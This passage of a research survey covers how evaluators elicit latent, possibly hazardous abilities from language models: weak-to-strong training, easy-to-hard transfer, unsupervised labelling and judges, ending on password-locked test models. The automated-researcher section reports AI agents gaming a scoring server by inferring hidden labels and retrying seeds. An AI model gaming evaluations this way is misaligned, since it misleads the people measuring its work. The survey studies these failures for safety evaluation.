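For chess, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tests bootstrapping, which replaces one large step in model size with several small ones. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for a larger one still, and so on up to the student. With two intermediate models, this improved performance gap recovered (PGR) on chess, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size where it had previously levelled off. The gains were small on the language tasks, and there were none on reward modeling. Bootstrapping helps only if small steps recover more of the gap than large ones, which was true only in chess. Evaluators may not be able to use it with human experts, since it requires a series of supervisors with capabilities between those of the experts and the model.

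For reward modeling, first fine-tuning the student on the dialogues, without any record of which replies people preferred, raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. No method worked well on all three kinds of task, and many standard techniques for noisy labels gave no improvement. Training on only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70 to 80%.

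### Why a student can beat its teacher, or copy it

A strong model can outperform its supervisor when it already has the knowledge a task requires and only needs the labels to work out what the task is. In the earlier example, a person grades French translations with a phrasebook. A fluent speaker who saw a few hundred of those grades could work out that the aim was to pick the better translation, and could then do it better than the grader.

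The supervisor's mistakes should also be hard for the student to learn. Burns and colleagues tested this by creating labels with different kinds of error. When they flipped correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels, because the mistakes had no pattern to learn. They then built a supervisor that used only some of the strong model's internal features, so that the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. The student hardly improved on this supervisor.

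The most extreme version added the weak label to each question as a stated opinion, so the student only had to repeat it. Average PGR fell to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. PGR varied widely with the kind of mistake, even among sets of labels with the same overall accuracy. An evaluator who knew that a panel of experts was right 70% of the time would therefore not know whether training on their labels would work. Scattered mistakes would do little harm, but the model could learn a misconception that the whole panel shared.

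The student also copies its supervisor more as training goes on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks and about 0.05 on reward modeling, compared with the end of training. But finding that point requires correct labels. Stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest gave only about a third of the gain on the language tasks.

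Training a strong model on weak labels can make the correct answer easier to find inside the model, even if the model also copies the labels' mistakes. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier on correct labels to read the answer from the large model's internal activations. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. An evaluator with a few trusted labels might therefore get better results by training on weak labels first and then using the trusted ones than by using either kind alone.

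### A bound on the student's gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Write $f^*$ for the correct answers, $w$ for the supervisor's predictions and $s$ for the student's, and measure the distance between any two by their average squared difference, $d(f,g) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]$. Then

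$$d(s, f^*) \;\le\; d(w, f^*) - d(s, w).$$

Under this bound, the student's true error is at most the supervisor's true error minus the disagreement between student and supervisor, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 0.40 and the misfit is 0.15, the student's error is at most 0.25.

The proof needs four assumptions, none of which restricts the supervisor. First, the task is to predict a number, and error means squared error. Second, the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This is true if training changes only the model's last linear layer. Third, the correct function $f^*$ is in that set. Fourth, training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor over the whole population of questions, not just a sample.

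The set is convex and contains both $s$ and the correct function $f^*$, so it also contains the line segment between them. Since $s$ is the point in the set closest to $w$, no step from $s$ along this segment can get closer to $w$. The angle at $s$ between the directions to $w$ and to $f^*$ must therefore be at least 90 degrees. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the side opposite it is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. So $d(w,f^*) \ge d(w,s) + d(s,f^*)$, and rearranging gives the bound.

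Charikar and colleagues tested the result on synthetic data and on three datasets of molecular properties such as solubility, and found that the student's gain closely followed the misfit. But on Lipop, a dataset about how readily compounds dissolve in fats, the student's error exceeded the simple bound with all eight supervisors. With the best supervisor, the error was 1.07 and the bound was 0.90. A second theorem allows for this by adding error terms, which shrink as the strong model becomes better able to represent the truth and as the number of labels grows. Halving the sampling terms, which depend on the number of labels, takes sixteen times as many labels.

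This result is attractive to evaluators because they can measure the misfit without correct labels. But the third assumption is that the strong model can represent the right answer, which is what an evaluation is supposed to find out. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one supervised the worse, the misfit matched the amount by which the student was worse than its supervisor. So if a model trained on virologists' verdicts disagrees with many of those verdicts, it may know more or less than the virologists, and the amount of disagreement won't show which.

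Later work relaxed the other assumptions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy. It also replaces the convex set with weighted averages of several strong models, which adds an error term that goes to zero as the number of models grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) relates the gain to expected misfit without requiring a convex set.

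Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that in classification the student's gain cannot exceed a constant times the square root of its disagreement with the supervisor. Training on weak labels reduces that disagreement, so it also lowers the maximum possible gain. This fits the overfitting that Burns and colleagues observed. Yao and colleagues proved a similar result for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A student that closely imitates an overconfident supervisor will also be overconfident.

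### Predicting success without correct labels

If evaluators could predict from the models alone how well weak-label training would work, they could partly avoid the unknown-ceiling problem. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tried to predict this from the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers a model converts each input into.

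Under their theory, the supervisor makes mistakes where its main representations cannot express the right answer, and the student copies such a mistake only if its own main representations can express it. Otherwise the student may memorise the mistake in training, but this has almost no effect on new questions. In one of their examples, the supervisor sees a noisy version of the answer and has a squared error of about 0.4. The student fits the supervisor's labels almost perfectly but has an error of only about 0.16 on new data. So a close fit to weak labels is not always harmful, because the harm depends on whether the student's main representations can express the supervisor's mistakes.

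From this, Xue and colleagues derived a measure of how much the student can express that the supervisor cannot, $\lVert P_s(I-P_w)\rVert$. The matrix $P_w$ picks out what the supervisor's main representations can express, $I-P_w$ picks out what they miss, and $P_s$ picks out the part of this that the student's main representations can express. Computing the measure requires inputs and both models' representations, but no correct answers. Xue and colleagues tested it on eight datasets by holding the strong model fixed and changing the supervisor. The supervisors were 150 small models for molecular data in one experiment, 22 text-embedding models in another, and 28 language models in a third, where the student was Qwen-7B. In all three experiments, the measure correlated strongly with the student's error.

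This would help an evaluator choose between several supervisors for the same model, but not estimate the student's accuracy. The measure also requires access to the supervisor's representations, which an evaluator can't get from human experts. An evaluator could perhaps train small models on the experts' labels and compare those models instead, if they made the same mistakes as the experts.

### How hazardous tasks differ from the experiment

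Burns and colleagues describe two ways their experiment differs from supervising models that know more than people do, both of which could make their results too optimistic.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" warns that future models may find human errors easier to imitate than its student models found the errors of weaker models, a problem it calls imitation saliency. Language models learn to predict human writing, but GPT-4 was not trained to predict the answers of a much smaller model. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, perhaps because those mistakes were unlike anything they had learned to predict. An expert's mistakes would be more familiar. A model trained on virologists' verdicts has probably read a great deal of virology, and could learn to give whatever verdict a virologist would give. If virologists wrongly believed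 that some approach could not work, the model might learn to reject it too. The evaluator would then be measuring what virologists believe, and would underestimate a model that knew better.

The other is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's training data probably included people answering questions much like those in the tests, for example on internet forums. If so, the student had already been trained on good answers, and training on the weak labels only had to elicit them. Knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to elicit.

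How much this matters depends on the kind of hazardous knowledge. Facts scattered through published papers are probably in the training data unless the developer removed them, so the experiment is a reasonable comparison for these. But to come up with a threat that nobody has thought of, the model would have to combine things it knows in a new way, with no example of the result to recall.

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment without this kind of leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students were vision models that had learned from images without category labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The larger student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42. A smaller student had a PGR of 0.58. So weak labels can bring out an ability that a model has never seen anyone demonstrate, though sorting photographs into familiar categories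 is very different from judging whether a new idea would work.

### Weak grades for reasoning and written answers

In most of these experiments, the model chose between fixed answers or predicted a number. Evaluators usually want to know about longer work, in which a model reasons for many steps and then produces a solution. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning on such problems when some of the grades are wrong. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, science problems and graph puzzles. A program graded only the final answer. To simulate a bad grader, they replaced the correct answer to some problems with the model's most frequent wrong answer.

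With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did about as well as with a fully correct answer key. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong. But Llama models on those subjects, and Qwen models on the graph puzzles, got worse results once half the answers were wrong.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models had learned beforehand. Qwen had seen far more mathematics in pretraining. When Llama was trained on mathematics, it memorised the answers it was given, fitting wrong ones almost as quickly as right ones, and it often reached correct answers by reasoning that did not support them. When the researchers first trained a small Llama model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning, it learned well even with 70% of the answers wrong. Fine-tuning on the solutions without the reasoning helped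 much less.

Weak grades are therefore most useful to an evaluator when the model already knows the subject well. A disappointing result is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or may only lack preparation for this kind of training. Extra pretraining could show which is true, but training on 52 billion tokens about a subject is closer to teaching than to elicitation. On a hazardous subject, it might create the ability the evaluator was trying to measure.

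These results may also not carry over to real experts, who are more likely to be wrong about hard problems or about a whole topic, because Rahman and colleagues chose at random which problems to corrupt. They also kept only problems that the model had solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. The training therefore made models more reliable at things they could already sometimes do, and the study does not show whether weak grades can bring out an ability that never appears in ordinary attempts.

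A written plan has no final answer for a program to check. Burns and colleagues left complicated generative tasks for future work, and the longest output their student models had to produce was a chess move. The evidence is therefore most limited for open-ended text, where evaluators of biological threats most need help.

### AI agents that search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train on weak labels. The agents worked with a small supervisor (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat), a larger student (Qwen3-4B-Base) and a dataset of chatbot replies in which the student had to predict which reply people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about \$18,000.

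This task was much like the reward modeling on which Burns and colleagues usually recovered only a tenth of the gap. The models and data differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but poor results on preference data aren't inevitable.

One method the agents found, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong about each example from the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model agrees. It then replaces each weak label with a corrected probability, trains the strong model on these, and repeats the process with the improved model. Another method reached a PGR of 0.75 by training on only half of the examples. It favors examples whose weak labels match those of other examples that the strong model represents similarly, which removes many labels that don't fit the strong model's representations.

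The methods were less reliable on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second best achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't elicit the model properly, because they asked it only for a one-letter choice between two replies.

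For a hazardous task, the main difficulty is that the search itself used correct labels. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the answers and returned a PGR. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, and the tests on new datasets give some protection against any it missed.

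An evaluator with only weak labels could not run such a server. They would have to search for a method on a harmless task that has an answer key, then apply the winning method to the hazardous task. They could not check whether it behaved there as it did on mathematics or as it did on coding. The harmless task would need to resemble the hazardous one in subject, in how much the strong model already knows, and in the kinds of mistake the graders make. The second-best method failed on coding because it relied on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker there.

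In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is more encouraging than the result on Sonnet 4. But this study also depended on measurable outcomes, because the researchers had benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour.

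Without such a measure, the agents would have to optimise for human reviewers' approval. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agent does not intend to deceive. The paper is about alignment research, but the same would presumably happen if agents tuned an elicitation method against the judgments of a few biosecurity experts. The agents would select the method whose answers the experts found most convincing, and some of those answers might be wrong in ways the experts could not see.

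## Eliciting with few labels, easy labels or none

An evaluator who has only weak labels for most of a hazardous task can try to improve on them in three ways. Experts might carefully answer a small number of the questions. There may also be easier questions on the same subject with known answers, which the evaluator can use instead. Or the evaluator can do without labels and search for a set of answers that fit together according to the model. Researchers have tested all three approaches, mostly on questions with two possible answers.

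### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between correct labels and weak ones. They priced a correct label at \$1 and a weak one at \$0.10. These dollars were notional because a real expert's label would cost far more. A small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, supplied weak labels for several of the yes-or-no tasks that Burns and colleagues used. The student, Llama-3 8B, trained first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. Mallen and Belrose used held-out labels to decide when to stop training, and counted them against the budget, as an evaluator would have to.

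Averaged over five tasks, buying only weak labels worked best with \$64 or less, buying a mixture worked best with \$256 to \$512, and buying only correct labels worked best from \$1,024. Weak labels cheaply show the student what the task is, but more of them add little once it has learned that. The table gives the best results from a second comparison, on three tasks, in which every prompt also contained two weakly labelled examples.

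| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| \$17 | 63% | 100% |
| \$65 | 75% | 100% |
| \$257 | 77% | 90% |
| \$1,025 | 84% | 30% |
| \$4,097 | 88% | 0% |

At \$257, nine in ten labels are weak, but the correct ones account for slightly more than half of the cost. The confidence loss did not help, but the two examples in the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points over plain fine-tuning, and it hardly mattered whether their labels were correct. Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels only for the questions where the partly trained student's predictions were least certain. This gave 79% accuracy at \$257, a gain within the margin of error.

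Larger models needed fewer labels. On a version of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, while 256 elicited most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. Mallen and Belrose consider the evidence for this trend weak, partly because OpenAI's earlier training of GPT-4o-mini may have made this test easy for it. If the trend holds for today's models, an evaluator should probably have experts label twenty questions carefully rather than two thousand quickly.

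That advice assumes that evaluators can buy correct labels. A panel of virologists can probably agree on the answer to a difficult laboratory question if it has enough time. For a new threat idea, more time and more experts would produce a better-informed opinion, but that opinion would still be a weak label.

### Training on easy questions

Another option is to train only on questions that people can answer reliably, and hope that the model carries the skill to harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how well this works by the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

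$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{unsupervised}}{\text{hard} - \text{unsupervised}}.$$

All three scores are for hard test questions. "Easy" and "hard" are the scores after training on easy or hard examples, and "unsupervised" is the score with a plain prompt. If the plain prompt gives 50%, easy training 58% and hard training 60%, the SGR is 80%. SGR starts from the strong model's own score, whereas PGR starts from the weak supervisor's, so SGR is a more direct measure of whether training was worthwhile.

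Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions, ranging from school science to college-level mathematics and science, and split them into easy and hard by school grade, expert rating, number of reasoning steps and several other measures. Their main model, Llama-2 70B, usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap with only eight or ten easy examples in the prompt. The model can hardly have learned college physics from so few examples, so they presumably brought out knowledge it already had.

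Easy examples can even be the better choice, because hard ones cost more to label and are mislabeled more often. When Hase and colleagues deliberately corrupted 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones, training on the easy examples gave better results on hard questions. Such error rates are realistic, since people who had or were studying for a physics PhD got up to 40% wrong on one set of graduate-level physics questions.

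The gains shrank when the difference in difficulty was large. On college questions, SGR was 74% after training on eighth-grade science and 57% after third-grade science. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found a much sharper decline. They measured difficulty by which questions models actually get wrong, using the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. In their statistical model, borrowed from educational testing, a language model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

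$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

Kordi and colleagues estimated the abilities and difficulties together, sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, and fine-tuned models on one group at a time. Models improved most on groups close in difficulty to the one they had trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest group helped with neighbouring groups but not with the harder half. When the training and test groups were far enough apart in difficulty, models often did worse than without fine-tuning.

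The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they used different kinds of model. Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model, trained only to predict text, so a few examples could bring out a lot. Kordi and colleagues used models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions, and compared each model's scores before and after further tuning. Evaluators usually test models that already follow instructions, so Kordi and colleagues' less encouraging result is probably the better guide.

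The training method also affects how well models generalize from easy problems to harder ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports tests on planning problems in which, for example, models trained on three-step plans were tested on five-step plans. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on the harder problems, and a form of reinforcement learning worked best, although scores still fell as problems became more complex. Transfer from one representation to another, such as from computer code to ordinary language, was more difficult. Evaluators who train a model on a task that a program can grade may therefore find that the gains carry over poorly to a written version.

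### What "easy" could mean for a hazardous task

In these studies, hard questions are mostly longer or more advanced versions of easy ones, and all have known answers. A hazardous task may instead be hard to label because nobody is allowed to try it. Hase and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to questions that people can't answer reliably with any amount of effort, such as unsolved scientific questions.

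For biological threats, an evaluator could use textbook questions as the easy ones, but these test recall more than judgement. Predicting the results of unpublished experiments, as in OpenAI's Bio-Probe, is closer to the real task. Work with harmless organisms is a different task from work with dangerous ones, but it can be just as difficult. In each case the training questions differ from the hazardous ones in more than difficulty. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues remark in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that training on easy data does not work well in practice when the hard data is different enough.

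Human intuition about difficulty is also unreliable, as Irregular's cybersecurity results suggested. Kordi and colleagues found that, on most datasets, school grade, question length and expert ratings had little or no correlation with how difficult models found the questions. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between answer length and difficulty on a mathematics benchmark.

An evaluator can partly check the method by ranking the labelled questions by how often models fail them, training on the easiest, and measuring how much this improves results on the harder ones. If the improvement fades before the hardest labelled questions, it is unlikely to extend to the hazardous ones. Even if it persists, the evaluator still has to argue that the hazardous questions are similar in kind to the labelled ones.

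### Using the model's own labels

Unsupervised elicitation uses no outside labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), in which a model labels a set of questions itself and then trains on those labels. ICM searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other.

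Write $D$ for a set of questions $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. To measure how predictable the labels are, the method shows the model all the labelled examples except one, asks how probable the missing label is, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$P_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big).$$

This total is high when all the labels follow a single idea that the model recognises, such as "this solution is mathematically correct". It can also be high if every label is the same, so the method subtracts $I(D)$, the number of pairs of labels that contradict each other. Two different answers to the same sum, for instance, cannot both be right. The full objective is

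$$U(D) = \alpha\, P_\theta(D) - I(D),$$

where the weight $\alpha$ was initially 50. There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search goes step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few questions and remove any contradictions. Eight questions worked well.
2. Pick another question, or one that already has a label. The search favours unlabelled questions with a logical connection to labelled ones.
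3. Give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of all the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try each consistent pair of labels for the two questions involved and keep the pair with the highest $U$.
5. Keep the new set of labels if $U$ has risen. If $U$ has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep the new set with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.
6. Lower the "temperature" $T$ a little and return to step 2.

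Accepting some steps that reduce $U$ lets the search recover from a bad start. With the published settings, the search accepts a step that lowers $U$ by 5 with a probability of about 61% at the beginning, when $T$ is 10, and about 2% after a thousand steps. It took two to four steps per question on average. Final accuracy fell only moderately even when all eight initial labels were wrong.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on the benchmarks' own labels or on labels from GPT-4o. The tasks were to judge solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), recognise common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choose the better of two chatbot replies (Alpaca), and guess which of two blog posts a man wrote.

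| Task | ICM labels | Benchmark labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

Each Alpaca label came from a single human annotator and the labels were weak, which is presumably why ICM could beat them. The blog task most resembles a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the model was better at it than the people who might have supervised it; five annotators got about 60% right. Prompting the model with human labels did not bring out its full ability, while ICM came within a point of training on correct labels.

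ICM labels also worked better than benchmark labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Wen and colleagues suspect that the mistakes in ICM labels fit the model's understanding of the task. The result gives evaluators another reason not to judge a set of labels by its accuracy alone.

The method can find only ideas that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues asked it to rank poems according to an undisclosed preference for poems that mention the sun, and it did no better than chance because the model couldn't infer that preference from the questions. "This solution is correct" is a prominent idea because textbooks and forums contain countless examples of people marking solutions. We don't know whether "this untested biological idea would work" is equally prominent, and an evaluator without labels can't easily find out.

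### Why coherent answers tend to be correct

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a mathematical explanation of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence $\chi$ of a set of answers as the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model would give all of them in sequence, with each answer conditional on the earlier ones. This means $-\chi$ is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's predictions. More coherent answers take fewer bits, and preferring them is a form of regularization, the standard statistical practice of penalising complicated explanations so that a method does not just memorise its data. ICM uses a similar measure in which each answer is conditional on all the others.

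The most coherent set of answers may not include the most likely answer to each question. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on chips. Mayonnaise on both is still the most probable combination, because people who choose mustard or another sauce for burgers are split between ketchup and other sauces for chips. A coherent set of answers can likewise include some that the model would not give if asked each question separately, which is how the method can correct mistakes.

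Suppose a set of answers includes $N$ questions, chosen at random, for which the correct answers are known. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy on all the questions differs from its accuracy on those $N$ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The bound is loose. It is about 32 percentage points with 1,000 known answers, a coherence of −100 bits and 95% confidence, and it is infinite with no known answers. Qiu and colleagues separately conjecture that coherence alone should work because a pretrained model has already been influenced by many correct answers in its training data. They also prove that the best starting model, in a worst-case sense, is the one whose predictions come closest to the process that generates the correct answers. This suggests that the method will be least reliable on questions unlike anything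 people have written about.

In preliminary experiments, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and its accuracy on problems it had not seen rose from roughly 30% to 40%. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but an evaluator would need correct answers to identify that round. In early trials the search sometimes settled on coherent but poor answers, so the researchers mixed in answers from the original model to keep the search stable.

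### Stress tests on less convenient data

Most tests of these methods use tidy datasets. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with three complications that real tasks are likely to have. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 70B without further training and had the models judge statements without first writing out their reasoning.

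They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it takes less compute. In bootstrapping, the model labels examples, relabels them with those labels in its prompt, and repeats. Shrivastava and colleagues had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's. The other methods were mostly probes, which read an answer from the model's internal activations. One, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get confident, opposite scores. The easy-to-hard method was a probe trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

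**Features more prominent than truth.** For each GSM8K problem, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions. When the prompt added that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Naturally occurring features were a bigger problem. When the task was to judge the factual accuracy of political claims from the LIAR dataset, every method except one family of combined probes gave labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy.

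This complication is likely in misuse evaluations. A threat idea may sound professional or alarming, or agree with what most virologists believe, and a model may represent any of these properties more strongly than whether the idea would work. The evaluator would then get labels that were consistent with each other but described the wrong property.

**Almost no examples of one class.** Canavan and colleagues used Ctrl-Z, a dataset of computer command sequences, some of which are malicious. They scored methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one, so 0.5 is chance. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which does not use those sequences, scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70B model but only 0.67 on the 8B model. Results were poor even with balanced data, which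 *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, attributes to misleading features such as answer length.

Evaluators will often have unbalanced data, since few of a model's threat ideas are likely to work. A result on GSM8K is mildly reassuring. Two kinds of probe did at least as well when every solution in the training set was wrong as they did on balanced data, and they did much worse only when every solution was right. But Canavan and colleagues found this result surprising, and a single mathematics dataset is weak evidence.

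**Questions the model cannot answer.** The researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements, which have no factual answer. A good method would give confident scores to the solutions and middling scores to the political claims, so nearly all the variation in scores would come from the mathematics. The measured share was below 60% for every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics alone. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

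The equivalent in a misuse evaluation is an idea that the model lacks the knowledge to judge. An evaluator needs to distinguish this case from one where the model can recognize that the idea would fail, because only that recognition is a sign of expertise. These methods could give the same confident score in both cases.

Such failures can easily go unnoticed, because evaluators usually detect them by comparing a method's answers with correct ones, and a hazardous task may have no correct answers available. A good score on GSM8K would not reveal the problem. Checking for internal consistency would not help either, since the method selects for it. Canavan and colleagues therefore recommend testing methods on datasets that have the same complications as the intended use. An evaluator could build such a dataset by combining harmless questions whose known answers are nearly all negative with some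 questions that nobody can answer.

Combining several probes, or adding easy labelled data to an unsupervised method, helped in some tests but not reliably. For example, the combined probes resisted the distraction of political leaning on LIAR but not a similar distraction in a dataset of offensive comments.

The study did not test weak-to-strong training or any other method that fine-tunes the model. Canavan and colleagues note that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to those in the unsupervised techniques they examined, so some of the same failures seem likely. But weak labels may offer some protection. Even inaccurate verdicts from biologists would indicate that the task is to judge whether an idea works rather than, say, whether it sounds alarming. If professional-sounding ideas impress the biologists, however, the labels would make the problem worse. Nobody has yet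 published a direct test of this in a hazardous domain.

### From judging an answer to producing one

Nearly all of these methods improve a model's judgement of whether a given answer is right, but misuse evaluators usually want to know whether the model can write a long plan or complete a task. A model may recognise a good plan without being able to write one.

An evaluator can improve a model's performance by having it make many attempts and letting a judge choose among them. Suppose 1% of the model's plans would work. A set of 100 attempts has a 63% chance of including at least one good plan, and a perfect judge would find it. A judge that passes 80% of good plans and 10% of bad ones would be respectable for a difficult subject, but if the evaluator picks at random from the plans it passes, the chance of getting a good one is only about 7.5%, because bad plans are so much more common.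 Used as a grader, the same judge would also overstate the model's success rate, passing 10.7% of plans when only 1% work.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, showed that the approach can work in mathematics. They trained judges on competition problems from the easiest three of five difficulty levels, with labels for both individual steps and final answers, then used the judges on problems from all five. A 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% right when a judge chose among 1,024 attempts per problem. Taking the most common answer among 256 attempts gave at most 46.0%, though part of the difference may come from the larger number of attempts. With such a judge as the reward in reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0%, compared with at most 31.4% from fine-tuning on worked solutions from all five levels.

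Wen and colleagues used a similar method to train a general chatbot. They labelled 5,000 pairs of replies with ICM, trained a judge on these labels, and used the judge to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet by reinforcement learning. On average, this version matched one trained with human labels, but it was worse at mathematics and coding. Another model scored the replies, so the comparison reflects that model's ratings rather than the chatbot's ability to complete difficult tasks. Judges trained on human labels also did clearly better on two of the hardest test sets, where most other judges were close to chance.

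A judge's mistakes matter more in reinforcement learning than in choosing among a few attempts, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, including bad answers that the judge mistakes for good ones. In mathematics, researchers can tell whether the model has really improved by checking its final answers, but with a biological plan they would see only that the judge's scores had gone up.

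An elicited judge might at least be able to grade finished work. Sun and colleagues' success with individual steps suggests dividing a plan into claims and having the judge assess each one. Many of the claims would be ordinary biology with known answers, so an evaluator could check the judge's accuracy on similar questions. But if a judge is right about 95% of claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will judge all ten claims in a plan correctly only 60% of the time. A plan can also fail because its steps don't fit together, or because it omits something that nobody thought to list as a claim.

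A judge made from the model under test probably shares its misconceptions. Comparing answers with each other might catch some mistakes. Qiu and colleagues had a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, assess GPT-5's solutions to difficult mathematics problems, some of which GPT-5 had been asked to make wrong but convincing. The wrong solutions looked more probable than the right ones when judged one at a time, but a score based on how well solutions to related problems supported each other ranked the right ones higher. Unintentional mistakes might be harder to catch this way, because a model that misunderstands a subject can make the same mistake in every answer, and those answers would support each other.

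For now, evaluators would probably do best to use an elicited judge to decide which answers experts should look at again. If the judge rates an idea highly that the experts have rejected, they can spend more time on it, and if the judge is wrong, they lose only that time. This would miss a workable idea that the judge and the experts both reject.

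## Tests on models with deliberately hidden abilities

If the best of several elicitation methods brings a model to 60% on a hazardous task, that may be the model's limit, or every method may have missed something. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that a latent ability may look the same as an absent one to someone who sees only the model's behaviour. Researchers get around this by building test models whose ability they already know. They train a password-locked model, which does a task well only when a password is in the prompt, and then try to recover the ability without the password.

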